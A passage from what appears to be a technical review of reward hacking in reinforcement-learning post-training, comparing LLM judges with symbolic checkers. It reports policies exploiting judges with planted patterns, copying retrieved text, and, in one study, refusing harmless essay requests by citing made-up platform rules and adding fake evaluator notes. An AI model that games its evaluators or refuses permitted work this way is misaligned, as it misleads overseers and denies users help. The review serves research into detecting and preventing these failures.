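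| The pattern that the policy produces most often | 2 of 12 runs |

In five of the 12 runs, the pattern the policy exploited first ranked highest on the product of how often the judge accepted it and how often the policy produced it, but not on either measure alone.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. In the 12 runs, the starting step was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, so exploitation would begin around step 60 for a pattern with an exposure of 4.6 and around step 120 for one with 2.3. This is probably because a pattern needs a few hundred rewarded examples before it spreads. Each exploited pattern had between 234 and 804 such examples. The actual step can easily be half or almost twice the predicted one.

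The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned six new policies, each with two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which the prediction from exposure differed from one of the simpler predictions, and recorded their forecasts before training. Exposure predicted the outcome correctly in all six runs. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have given the wrong prediction in four runs, and the policy's habits alone in the other two.

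The planting is the study's main limitation. None of the three control runs showed exploitation within 300 steps, even though they used the most vulnerable judge and hard problems. The experiment therefore shows which weakness a policy exploits once it produces several kinds of bad answer, but not how often a policy starts producing them without planting. The collapse that Zhao and colleagues ran into by accident shows that this can happen. Fine-tuning data are a plausible source of such habits. In Khalifa and colleagues' Countdown-Code experiments, which Lyu and colleagues cite, reward hacking in 1% of the fine-tuning examples was enough for the behavior to return during reinforcement learning.

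### Hard prompts make an exploit worth more

All 12 cases of exploitation came from training on hard problems, which the original policy solved in one or two of eight attempts. The 12 runs on easy problems, which it solved in five to seven of eight attempts, produced none. Some patterns in those runs had exposures as high as 9.4 and still did not spread.

GRPO's arithmetic explains most of this. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer has the advantage

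√(7 × (1 − q) / (8 × q))

With one accepted answer out of eight, this gives the 2.47 from the very first example of a GRPO group. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. Here is what that does to a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time:

| | Hard problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers accepted | 20% | 64% |
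| Advantage if the judge accepts the exploit | +1.87 | +0.70 |
| Advantage if the judge rejects it | −0.47 | −1.25 |
| Average advantage of the exploit | +0.94 | −0.08 |

A pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the rest of the group. On hard problems, the exploit succeeds three times as often as the policy's other answers, so training strongly favors it. On easy problems, solving the problem works slightly more often than the exploit, so training gradually removes the exploit. When Lyu and colleagues added this condition to their score, the score separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did.

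Developers can't avoid the problem by training only on easy prompts, because the policy learns nothing from groups in which every answer is right. Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, reduces the value of an accepted exploit but leaves it about twice as high on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems in this experiment came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference.

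### Blocking one exploit leads to the next

An obvious response is to find the pattern that a policy exploits and reject it by rule. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with one pattern blocked this way, and the policy still exploited the judge in all four. In two of the runs they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited in the original run, and it began exploiting another one only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original. In the other two they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy still exploited the same pattern first as it had originally.

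Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary answers, so the policy gained almost no advantage from using the pattern.

Exposure decides which exploit spreads first, but the judge's acceptance rate has more influence on which one remains. In four of the six runs with two planted patterns, the judge accepted the slower pattern more often than the one that spread first, and in three of those four the slower pattern had replaced the other by step 300. At first, the exploits compete with honest attempts, and the judge accepts about a fifth of those. Once one exploit fills most of a group and the judge accepts it 61% or 69% of the time, only a pattern with an even higher acceptance rate can get a positive advantage.

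### Judges that reason before they score

The exploits described so far are crude enough that a person would spot them immediately. A judge that reasons through an answer before scoring it might spot them too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests whose answers no program can check.

Liu and colleagues borrowed a design that Gao and colleagues had used for reward models, which treats a stronger model's scores as the truth. Their "gold-standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges learned to do this by imitating the gold judge's reasoning,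 then improved through reinforcement learning. Each small judge then served as the only reward for three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in runs of up to 1,200 steps. During these runs, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts, but the policies did not train on those scores.

Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

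With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the answers to find out why and found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy had learned to refuse harmless requests. Asked for a short essay about personal habits, it refused, cited a platform rule it had made up, and added what looked like an evaluator's note approving the refusal. They inspected more than 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout.

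The gold judge's prompt already contained rules against such answers because Liu and colleagues had seen similar ones in earlier tests. They rewrote the prompt several times to target the new strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the experiment. On the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from a baseline model. In creative writing, the Llama policy won 89.6% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) but behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On hard prompts it won only 39.1%. In a further experiment, the training judge compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, which took about six times as long. The resulting policy scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again with answers that misled the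 judge. The other two policies did much worse on the benchmark, so this training does not produce such a strategy in every model.

### Agreement on a static test did not predict the outcome

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each small judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 examples, again using Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100.

| Small judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Did its policies end with high gold scores? |
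|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | no |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | no |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | yes |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | no |
| 8B, very short reasoning | 79.9 | no |

The 14B judge agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did, but the policies trained with it got much lower gold scores. The 4B reasoning judge and the 8B judge that had never seen the gold judge's reasoning were practically tied in the static test but had opposite results in training. The judge with the highest agreement, which received a list of grading criteria for every prompt, also failed.

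One reason is that the static test used answers by ordinary language models, while the policies soon wrote answers unlike any of them.

The policies that the gold judge scored highest were the ones that refused to write essays, so its scores are not proof of quality either. The small judges probably learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so policies that fooled them also fooled the gold judge. Judges trained without examples of that reasoning had different weaknesses, and the gold judge detected when policies exploited them. On this reading, the experiment shows that a reasoning judge can copy a stronger judge more faithfully, but not that it makes policies more useful to people.

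An accurate judge can also be of little use if it gives most answers in a group the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how often two answers in a group tie, separately from whether the verdicts are right. If six of eight answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs (54%) are ties.

### Policies that copied their sources

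A policy can also satisfy a criterion literally while defeating its purpose. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best passages along with the user's question. An LLM judge can check the answer without a reference solution by testing whether the passages support it. This is a sensible test for invented claims, but an answer made of sentences copied from the passages passes almost automatically.

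In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models for this task with GRPO and a related algorithm. The reward came from formulas that take little compute, compare words and approximate the criteria that such judges apply, rather than from a judge itself. The policies learned to copy text. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, the policies trained with the system's own software answered 21% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 51% for the model before training. Only answers that a policy stated itself counted. Across 12 retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.74), although a judge without access to the correct answers would have rated the copied text as highly faithful.

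Accuracy fell when the copied text replaced an answer. When a policy answered first and copied afterwards, its answer was as good as before, and the only drawback for the user was the extra text. Policies also repeated the question, which did not measurably reduce accuracy.

In the same study, a common automated measure of faithfulness returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the original model's answers to the same questions. The average leaves out these unscored answers, which is a problem for anyone who relies on it. The study also found that a penalty for badly formatted output, meant to discourage gaming, made the copying worse. The copy rate reached 0.99 with the penalty, compared with 0.27 in runs that used only a cleaning step.

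Nagori's reward was a formula, so the experiment does not by itself show that a real faithfulness checker would have the same effect. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) partly addresses this. It reports that, in answers by a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, sentences the model wrote itself were 3.7 times as likely to lack support as sentences it copied. A reward for supported sentences therefore favors copying. After GRPO training on such a reward, the model copied and almost stopped writing its own sentences. Adding a KL penalty also led it to write less.

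*Copying Is Not Grounding* proposes a reward that credits only sentences that the model wrote itself, that add something to the question and that the passages support. This reduced copying and led the model to write more supported sentences of its own. Two LLM judges rated the resulting answers above those of every other trained model but only level with those of the original model, so by their ratings the new reward prevented the damage without improving the answers overall.

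### Wrong rejections teach a policy to refuse

Most research focuses on a judge's false positives because exploits depend on them. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue, 2026) found that false negatives can spread further. In 814 training runs, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions from memory or to decline when they didn't know.

The policy memorized individual wrong answers that a judge accepted, but it learned to refuse new questions on a topic when a judge repeatedly rejected correct answers about it. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the policy trained on its verdicts refused 98% of new questions of that type. To confirm the cause, Yue changed only those 12 verdicts by hand, and refusals rose from 5% to 90%. The loss was not visible in the policy's overall accuracy or refusal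 rate because the topic was a small part of the test.

A policy can learn to decline questions in the same way that it learns an exploit. If correct answers on a topic almost never earn a reward, declining is the better choice. The policy then learns to decline similar questions, including ones it has never seen, whereas a single wrong fact doesn't generalize in this way.

By contrast, the policies learned little of what the judges knew, and that knowledge added only about one corrected answer per hundred questions. In this setting, a policy did not need a judge. A policy rewarded for giving the answer that most of the model's own untrained samples agreed on scored as well as one rewarded using the answer key, and this reward did not wipe out the topic. It suits a task where the aim is to know when to decline, but it cannot teach a model facts that its samples usually get wrong.

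### Making a judge harder to exploit

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it resists exploitation. Lyu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model with a verifier that other researchers had fine-tuned from it. The verifier was more accurate on the policy's normal answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it also accepted several of the bad patterns more often. On hard problems, policies exploited the verifier in all three runs but exploited the original model in only one.

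A low false-positive rate on the patterns themselves protected a judge from exploitation. xVerify, a verifier with only half a billion parameters, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of the problems, and no policy exploited it. Newer general models don't reliably have such low rates. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted one pattern 85% of the time and almost none of the others. Its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted no pattern more than 1.5% of the time, so Lyu and colleagues calculated that a policy could not exploit it and did not train one against it.

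Zhao and colleagues got similar protection from better training data. They started with 160,000 graded answers that others had used to train a verifier. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution and kept only its first sentence, which normally states a plan without solving anything. They labeled these sentences as wrong answers, added them to the data and fine-tuned two Qwen models. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, accepted almost none of the ten empty answers on the mixed-subject questions, none of which had appeared in the added data. Its agreement with human graders on real answers remained high (0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance), so it had not simply become stricter.

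The protection was less complete on a set of open-domain questions, where the larger model still accepted some of the empty answers about 5% of the time. The training also covered only one kind of trick. Zhao and colleagues point out that phrases from the end of a solution, such as claims that a check succeeded, might fool the model even though opening phrases no longer do.

Another defense is to have the judge solve the problem before it sees the policy's answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model judged its own answers to grade-school mathematics problems and learned from the verdicts. With three of five random seeds, one round of training raised the share of answers that passed from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share that matched the known solution stayed at about 24%. The answers also fooled a Qwen judge more often than before.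 A verifier that solved each problem before comparing its result with the policy's accepted about 0.5% of the wrong answers throughout. This defense works only if the verifier can solve the problem and there is a single result to compare, which rules out essays and tasks at the limit of what models can do.

Fixed rules can also replace a judge for checks that need no judgment. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trained a model to use software tools, reports that a lenient LLM grader contributed to repeated reward collapses in one group of tasks by penalizing invalid tool calls too little. The developers tightened other checks, shortened the attempts, and had the software end an attempt with zero reward as soon as a call was malformed. Training was then stable for the 100 reported steps. Since they made the changes together, *Maco-RL* doesn't show which one mattered most.

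Lyu and colleagues recommend auditing the judge and the starting policy together before training. The audit measures how often the judge rewards each known pattern and how often the policy produces it, then multiplies the two rates to get the pattern's exposure. Among their runs on hard problems, 12 of the 13 with a highest exposure of at least 1.92 led to exploitation, and none of the eight below that threshold did. The threshold will differ for other models and longer runs. The audit takes little compute, because 4,000 sampled answers are about 5% of what one of their training runs generates.

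This kind of audit can only cover patterns that somebody has listed, and it describes the policy before training. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, false refusals rose sharply after 700 steps or more. The original Llama model presumably almost never wrote such refusals, so an exposure score calculated beforehand would probably have been close to zero. Monitoring during training would have caught the collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw, because the answers suddenly became very short. But in Liu and colleagues' runs, even the score from a stronger judge kept improving, and they discovered the problem by reading the answers.

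## Symbolic checkers as rewards, and the case for them

A symbolic checker picks out one part of an answer, such as a final number or a piece of code, and applies a fixed test to it. It ignores the rest, so it would give no reward to the false refusals that misled gpt-oss-120b. If the test result alone sets the reward, researchers can call this hard symbolic feedback.

Some arguments for using symbolic checkers as rewards follow from how the checkers work, while others are predictions about training that only experiments can settle.

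### Matching a final answer

Suppose the stored solution to a mathematics problem is 1/2 and the policy's answer is 0.5. A typical checker works like this:

1. It searches the text for the place where the final answer should be. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a policy that had to put the answer in a set format, for example inside a box. Text outside the box has no effect on this verdict.
2. It strips spaces, currency signs and similar formatting from both answers.
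3. It compares the two strings. "0.5" and "1/2" differ, so a checker that stopped here would reject a correct answer.
4. It converts both strings into mathematical expressions, using a computer algebra system such as the Python library SymPy.
5. It subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies. Here 1/2 − 0.5 gives 0, so the answer passes and earns 1.

A symbolic checker can also confirm that x(x + 1) equals x² + x by subtracting one from the other and simplifying the result to zero. Rounded answers are harder to check because 1/3 − 0.333 leaves a small remainder, so the developer has to choose how large a difference to accept. A fixed tolerance of 0.001 accepts 0.333 for 1/3, but it also accepts 0.0005 when the correct answer is 0.001.

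An answer matcher does not examine the reasoning, so a policy that makes two mistakes that cancel out earns the full reward.

### Running a program or checking a proof

For code, the checker runs the policy's program on prepared inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the two tests check that [3, 9, 2] gives 9 and [−5, −2] gives −2. A common mistake is to start with a maximum of 0 and replace it whenever a larger number appears. That program returns 9 on the first test but 0 on the second.

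A program that passes half its tests earns 0 if the reward requires every test to pass, and 0.5 if the reward is the share of tests passed. Partial credit lets the policy learn from a group in which no program is fully correct, but GRPO's normalization exaggerates the credit. When one program in a group of eight earns 0.5 and the others earn 0, its advantage is 2.47, the same as if it had passed every test.

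A proof checker covers all cases instead of a sample. Lean, a widely used one, is a language for writing theorems and proofs and a program that verifies each step. The developer supplies a formal statement, such as a + b = b + a for all natural numbers a and b, and the policy supplies a proof. The policy could cite this same theorem from Lean's library. If it cites the wrong theorem, Lean rejects the proof and reports where the mismatch is.

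Once Lean accepts the proof, the statement holds for every pair of numbers, whereas a test suite checks only some of them. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, so if the developer translated the original problem wrongly, a valid proof may not solve it.

Other checkers test whether a text meets explicit instructions. If a user asks for at least 200 words, no commas and three bullet points, a short script can check all three, though it does not measure the quality of the text. Fixed rules can also enforce a preference about style. To stop its model from mixing languages, DeepSeek rewarded the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language, so 180 English words out of 200 earned 0.9. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this slightly lowered the model's performance, but people found the reasoning easier to read.

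### Feedback that locates the error

A failed test or a wrong final number shows that something is wrong but not where. GRPO then lowers the probability of every token in the answer, including those in correct steps. Many symbolic tools could provide more detail. A compiler, for example, lists the faulty lines.

Jha, Jana and colleagues (2024), in *RLSF*, used such details to give each token its own reward. Their method, reinforcement learning via symbolic feedback, has two requirements: the output must be in a formal language, and a tool must be able to assess it segment by segment. In one task, small language models translated a plain-English description of a program into C++. The reward worked as follows:

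- If the program did not compile, tokens in faulty lines earned 0 and tokens in the other lines earned 1.
- If it compiled, every token earned 1 plus the share of tests that the program passed.

A ten-line program with one faulty line earned 0 on that line and 1 on the other nine. A program that compiled and passed three of four tests earned 1.75 on every token.

Jha and colleagues compared this with a reward of 1 if the program compiled and 0 otherwise. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned models. The table shows the share of programs that passed all their tests.

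| Model | Fine-tuning only | Compiles or not | Token-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma, 2B | 9.0% | 12.8% | 28.8% |
| Stable Code, 3B | 10.0% | 9.2% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek Coder, 1.3B | 1.6% | 3.9% | 14.5% |

The difference is large, but only the token-level reward included test results. The comparison therefore cannot show how much locating the errors helped.

Their chemistry experiments are a fairer comparison because both rewards used the same checks. The models wrote molecules in SMILES, a notation in which C1CCCCC1 is a ring of six carbon atoms and the two 1s mark where the ring closes. If the last 1 is missing, the chemistry program RDKit reports an unclosed ring, and the training program can penalize the character responsible. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the reference molecule.

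| Model and task | Pass or fail | Token-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, molecule from a description | 4.0% | 13.6% |
| Mistral 7B, product of a reaction | 10.4% | 21.3% |
| Mistral 7B, reactants for a product | 28.5% | 32.1% |
| Galactica 1.3B, molecule from a description | 2.7% | 8.5% |
| Galactica 1.3B, product of a reaction | 11.7% | 19.8% |
| Galactica 1.3B, reactants for a product | 26.1% | 34.5% |

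When a predicted product contained an atom that none of the reactants had, Jha and colleagues penalized that atom. But they penalized the whole answer when the predicted reactants lacked an atom that the product needed, because a missing atom has no token to penalize.

Detailed feedback is especially valuable when a policy almost never succeeds. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved 1% of the test games, and training with a pass-or-fail reward left it at 1%. With token-level rewards computed by SymPy, it reached 26%. At a 1% success rate, 92% of GRPO's groups of eight would contain no correct answer. (Jha and colleagues trained with PPO, where rare successes cause a similar problem.)

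Token-level rewards can also introduce new distortions. Under the C++ rule, a program that compiles but does nothing useful earns 1 on every token, while an almost complete solution with one typing error earns slightly less on average. If the training algorithm sums the token rewards, a longer program also earns more than an equally good shorter one, which brings back length bias even without a judge.

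### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

The name RLVR comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models that Nathan Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024. They used RLVR as the final training stage, after fine-tuning on examples and training on preferences. The prompts were mathematics problems with known answers and requests with constraints that a script could check. The model received a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise.

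DeepSeek went further with R1-Zero, which skipped the earlier stages and learned from fixed rules alone. Its reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. The format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between two tags. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why they did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks. They had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training. Retraining a reward model to keep up with the policy would also have taken a lot of compute and complicated the process.

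R1-Zero was hard to read and weak at general tasks such as writing, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages. Dev1 to Dev3 are the intermediate versions:

| Model | Training added at this stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev1 | fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 50.1% | 77.0% |
| Dev2 | reinforcement learning with fixed rules | 74.0% | 55.8% | 73.2% |
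| Dev3 | fine-tuning on reasoning and general data | 78.1% | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| R1 | rules, plus reward models in the last 400 steps | 79.8% | 87.6% | 92.3% |

Training with rules raised the mathematics score by 15 points but did little for the two tests of general requests. The final stage improved the scores on those two tests but did little for mathematics. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) suggests that preference rewards became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. That is plausible, but the table can't confirm it because DeepSeek doesn't report a run with the stages in a different order.

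These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and they were never a direct test of rules against judges, because no matching run used a reward model on the same mathematics problems. The reward was also not the only cause of R1-Zero's gain, since its accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of its answers. The large final gains on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard may partly reflect R1 learning to write answers that LLM judges score highly. Such judges score both benchmarks, and DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to produce the labels for its helpfulness reward model.

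R1's influence is less doubtful. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), a researcher called the model "quite influential" among AI researchers and linked it to almost all of that year's reinforcement learning work on LLMs.

### The argument for replacing judges

The argument can be stated as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A checker gives the same answer the same verdict every time.
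2. Style, length and the user's opinion do not affect the verdict.
3. The reward stays accurate while the policy optimizes against it.
4. Each verdict is cheap.
5. Developers should therefore use a checker instead of a judge wherever one exists.

Answer matchers and proof checkers are **repeatable** by design, and test suites are repeatable if they have no flaky tests. But repeatability alone is a weak reason to prefer a checker. A program that always rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2 is repeatable but wrong, and unbiased noise from a judge mostly averages out over a long training run.

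**Indifference to style** also follows from the design, but only for the part of the reward that measures correctness, and most developers add rewards for format. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) trained small Qwen models on GSM8K with a widely used set of rules. The rules gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 more for passing four checks of tags and number format, so a wrong answer in perfect format earned 3 of 5 points.

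If every answer in a group has perfect format, the 3 points for format cancel when GRPO subtracts the mean. Until then, improving format competes with improving correctness as a way to raise the reward. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy earned close to the maximum format reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained another policy with a modified update, and it solved more problems while focusing slightly less on format.

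**Accuracy under optimization** is the most important premise, and it needs evidence. We have a good theoretical reason to expect it. If the goal is a correct final answer, an exact matcher measures the goal itself, so optimization cannot make the reward and the goal diverge, which is what happened with the proxy reward models of Gao and colleagues. The argument has two gaps, because real matchers make mistakes and developers usually want more than correct final answers.

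A policy rewarded with correct verdicts may still improve unevenly. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the harder MATH dataset with a rule-based reward. After 250 steps, accuracy had risen in every group of questions. Between steps 250 and 1,000, it rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. They call this a form of reward hacking, which seems too strong a term when the policy earns its rewards with correct answers. However, the rising average reward did hide the decline on hard questions.

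Some developers trust checkers enough to drop the KL penalty, which limits how far training moves a model from a reference model. Ackermann and colleagues note that the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 describe training without this penalty, while Kimi K2 kept it.

Checking an answer to a mathematics problem takes **little compute**. R1-Zero's training required about 5.3 million verdicts, for 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, and an answer matcher can supply these in a tiny fraction of the time that a large judge needs. For software engineering, however, the tests took so long that Guo and colleagues did not apply reinforcement learning there at scale. Somebody also has to write the solutions, tests or formal statements that a checker uses, which may take a lot of work in a new domain.

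The conclusion also assumes, without saying so, that a pass or a fail carries enough information to learn from. Pan and colleagues describe rule-based rewards as interpretable but typically sparse. On problems that a policy almost never solves, a checker almost always returns zero, while a judge that gives credit for a promising first step could still provide a useful training signal. A careful developer would then weigh the judge's biases against the checker's lack of signal, or look for a tool that locates errors.

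### A rule and a judge on the same problems

Ackermann and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a direct test of the third premise. They repeated their GSM8K training with an LLM judge, Qwen2.5 1.5B, in place of the rule for correctness. The judge received the problem, the correct solution and the policy's reasoning and answer, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. They rescaled this score to the rule's range and left the format rewards unchanged.

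| Training | 0.5B policy, rule | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, rule | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No extra brake | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a safeguard, the judge's scores climbed steeply while test accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policies had started to write unnecessary brackets and made-up tags, which the judge rewarded. The larger policy had solved more than a third of the test problems before training, but by the end it solved almost none.

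The result is striking because the judge was given the correct solution. A model of that size can usually tell whether two numbers match, but this one failed on the unusual text that optimization produced, much as the judges did in experiments by Zhao et al. and Lyu et al.

The test does not fully isolate the judge's fallibility. The rule saw only the extracted answer, whereas the judge also read the reasoning, so the policy had much more text that could influence the judge. A fairer comparison would show the judge only the two final answers. In addition, the results for the larger policy come from one run per setting, while those for the smaller policy are averages over three.

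The judge was a small model from a generation long out of date. Ackermann and colleagues also tried judges with 3 and 4 billion parameters and got better results. The experiment therefore supports choosing a rule over a weak judge when both are available, but it does not show how large the difference would be with a strong judge.

A model that solves 3% of problems before training and 52% afterwards has probably learned some mathematics, but it has probably also learned to put its answer where the rule requires it. All the policies had to learn the same format, so the gap between the rule and the judge is more informative than the rise from the starting score.

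### Changing the update instead of the judge

Gradient regularization, in the last row of the table, is Ackermann and colleagues' alternative to replacing exploitable judges. It leaves the judge unchanged and alters how the policy learns from it.

The gradient measures how the average reward responds to small changes in the policy's parameters. A large gradient means that a tiny change has a large effect. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of this kind. If three extra brackets raise a wrong solution from 1 to 5 without changing its meaning, the judge must be wrong about at least one of the two versions. They therefore add a penalty for steepness:

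objective = average reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing this exactly would be expensive, so they approximate it:

1. Calculate the usual gradient, g₁, of the training loss.
2. Move the parameters a tiny distance, ε × g₁, in the direction that makes the loss worse.
3. Calculate the gradient again at that point, using the same answers. Call it g₂.
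4. Return to the original parameters and update them with g₁ + γ × (g₂ − g₁) / ε.

The difference between g₁ and g₂ shows how quickly the gradient changes nearby. In the mathematics runs, γ and ε were both 0.001, so apart from some clipping, the formula reduces to g₂, and the policy learned from the gradient at the slightly shifted parameters.

The method adds little compute time because it doesn't require generating new answers. In the MATH runs, generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step, and the update took 0.15 seconds with the method and 0.06 seconds without it, so a whole step took about 1% longer.

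With the judge as the reward, gradient regularization raised the smaller policy's accuracy from 20.7% to 41.0% and the larger one's from 1.9% to 67.8%, beating the KL penalty in both cases. With regularization, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge also matched a 4-billion-parameter judge used without it. This saved little time in this setup, where training took 84 minutes instead of 88.

Even with regularization, policies trained with the judge solved fewer problems than those trained with the rule and no regularization, by 11 percentage points for the smaller policy and 5 for the larger. When the rule-trained policies were also regularized, the gaps were 15 and 8 points. These results give no reason to prefer the judge where an answer matcher is available. They matter more for tasks that have no checker, where the choice is whether to regularize a policy trained with a judge.

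The method also has a limitation, which Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. It steers the policy away from sharp peaks, but a judge can also be wrong over a broad, flat region. A steady preference for longer answers is probably an error of this kind, since each extra sentence raises the score only a little. The theory gives no reason to expect the method to remove such a bias, and the method could even favor the bias over sharper, correct distinctions.

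Their proof is also limited by its assumption that true quality changes gradually between similar answers. In mathematics, 41 and 42 look alike even when only one is correct. The assumption is more reasonable if "similar" means similar in meaning, but there is no agreed way to measure this for language models.

### Improvement under random rewards

Another objection is that a model's improvement under RLVR does not always come from the accuracy of the reward, which weakens the evidence for checkers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, about three quarters of the 29.1-point gain with correct rewards.

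Random rewards should not change a model on average, because each answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect they do have to GRPO's clipping. If clipping limits changes in a token's probability to 20%, a token with a probability of 2% reaches the upper limit at 2.4%. A token with a probability of 85% would reach it at 102%, which is impossible, so the upper limit never applies to that token. Over many updates, this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

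One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math is writing its reasoning as code, even though nothing runs the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards, and answers that contained code were more often correct. Llama and OLMo models lacked this useful habit and mostly gained little or nothing from random rewards.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed more than half of them word for word. It never did so on problems published after its release. The model had probably seen the test questions during its original training, so even an uninformative reward could help it retrieve memorized answers. When the researchers trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards improved its performance consistently.

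The two explanations are compatible. Clipping explains how training without information can strengthen an existing tendency, and memorized questions help explain why this raised the score so much on that test.

The objection weakens many claims about RLVR that rest on one Qwen model and one familiar benchmark, but it does little to support using judges as rewards. A judge's preference for brackets is a systematic error that a policy can exploit, whereas random rewards contain no such pattern. This difference may explain why a random reward helped one Qwen model while a judge given the correct solution ruined another, though the models and training settings also differed.

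Clipping also can't explain the gap between the rule and the judge in the GSM8K runs. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update with each batch of answers, so the probabilities had not changed when they calculated the update, and the clipping limits never applied. With the same model, problems and algorithm, changing the source of the correctness score lowered the larger policy's final accuracy from 72.9% to 1.9%.

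A comparison like this, in which only the reward changes, is better evidence for a checker than a rise from the starting score. A developer can find out how much an accurate reward contributes by adding a control run with random rewards and testing every policy on problems written after the model's original training. Repeating the experiment with a second model family would show whether the result depends on behavior specific to one family.

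## Where symbolic checkers misjudge or are gamed

The main argument for symbolic checkers, that the reward stays accurate while a policy optimizes against it, depends on the checker being exact. The checkers developers use reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. Even a checker that applies its rule without error can reward poor work, because it tests only the outcome, not how the policy reached it.

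### Correct answers in an unexpected form

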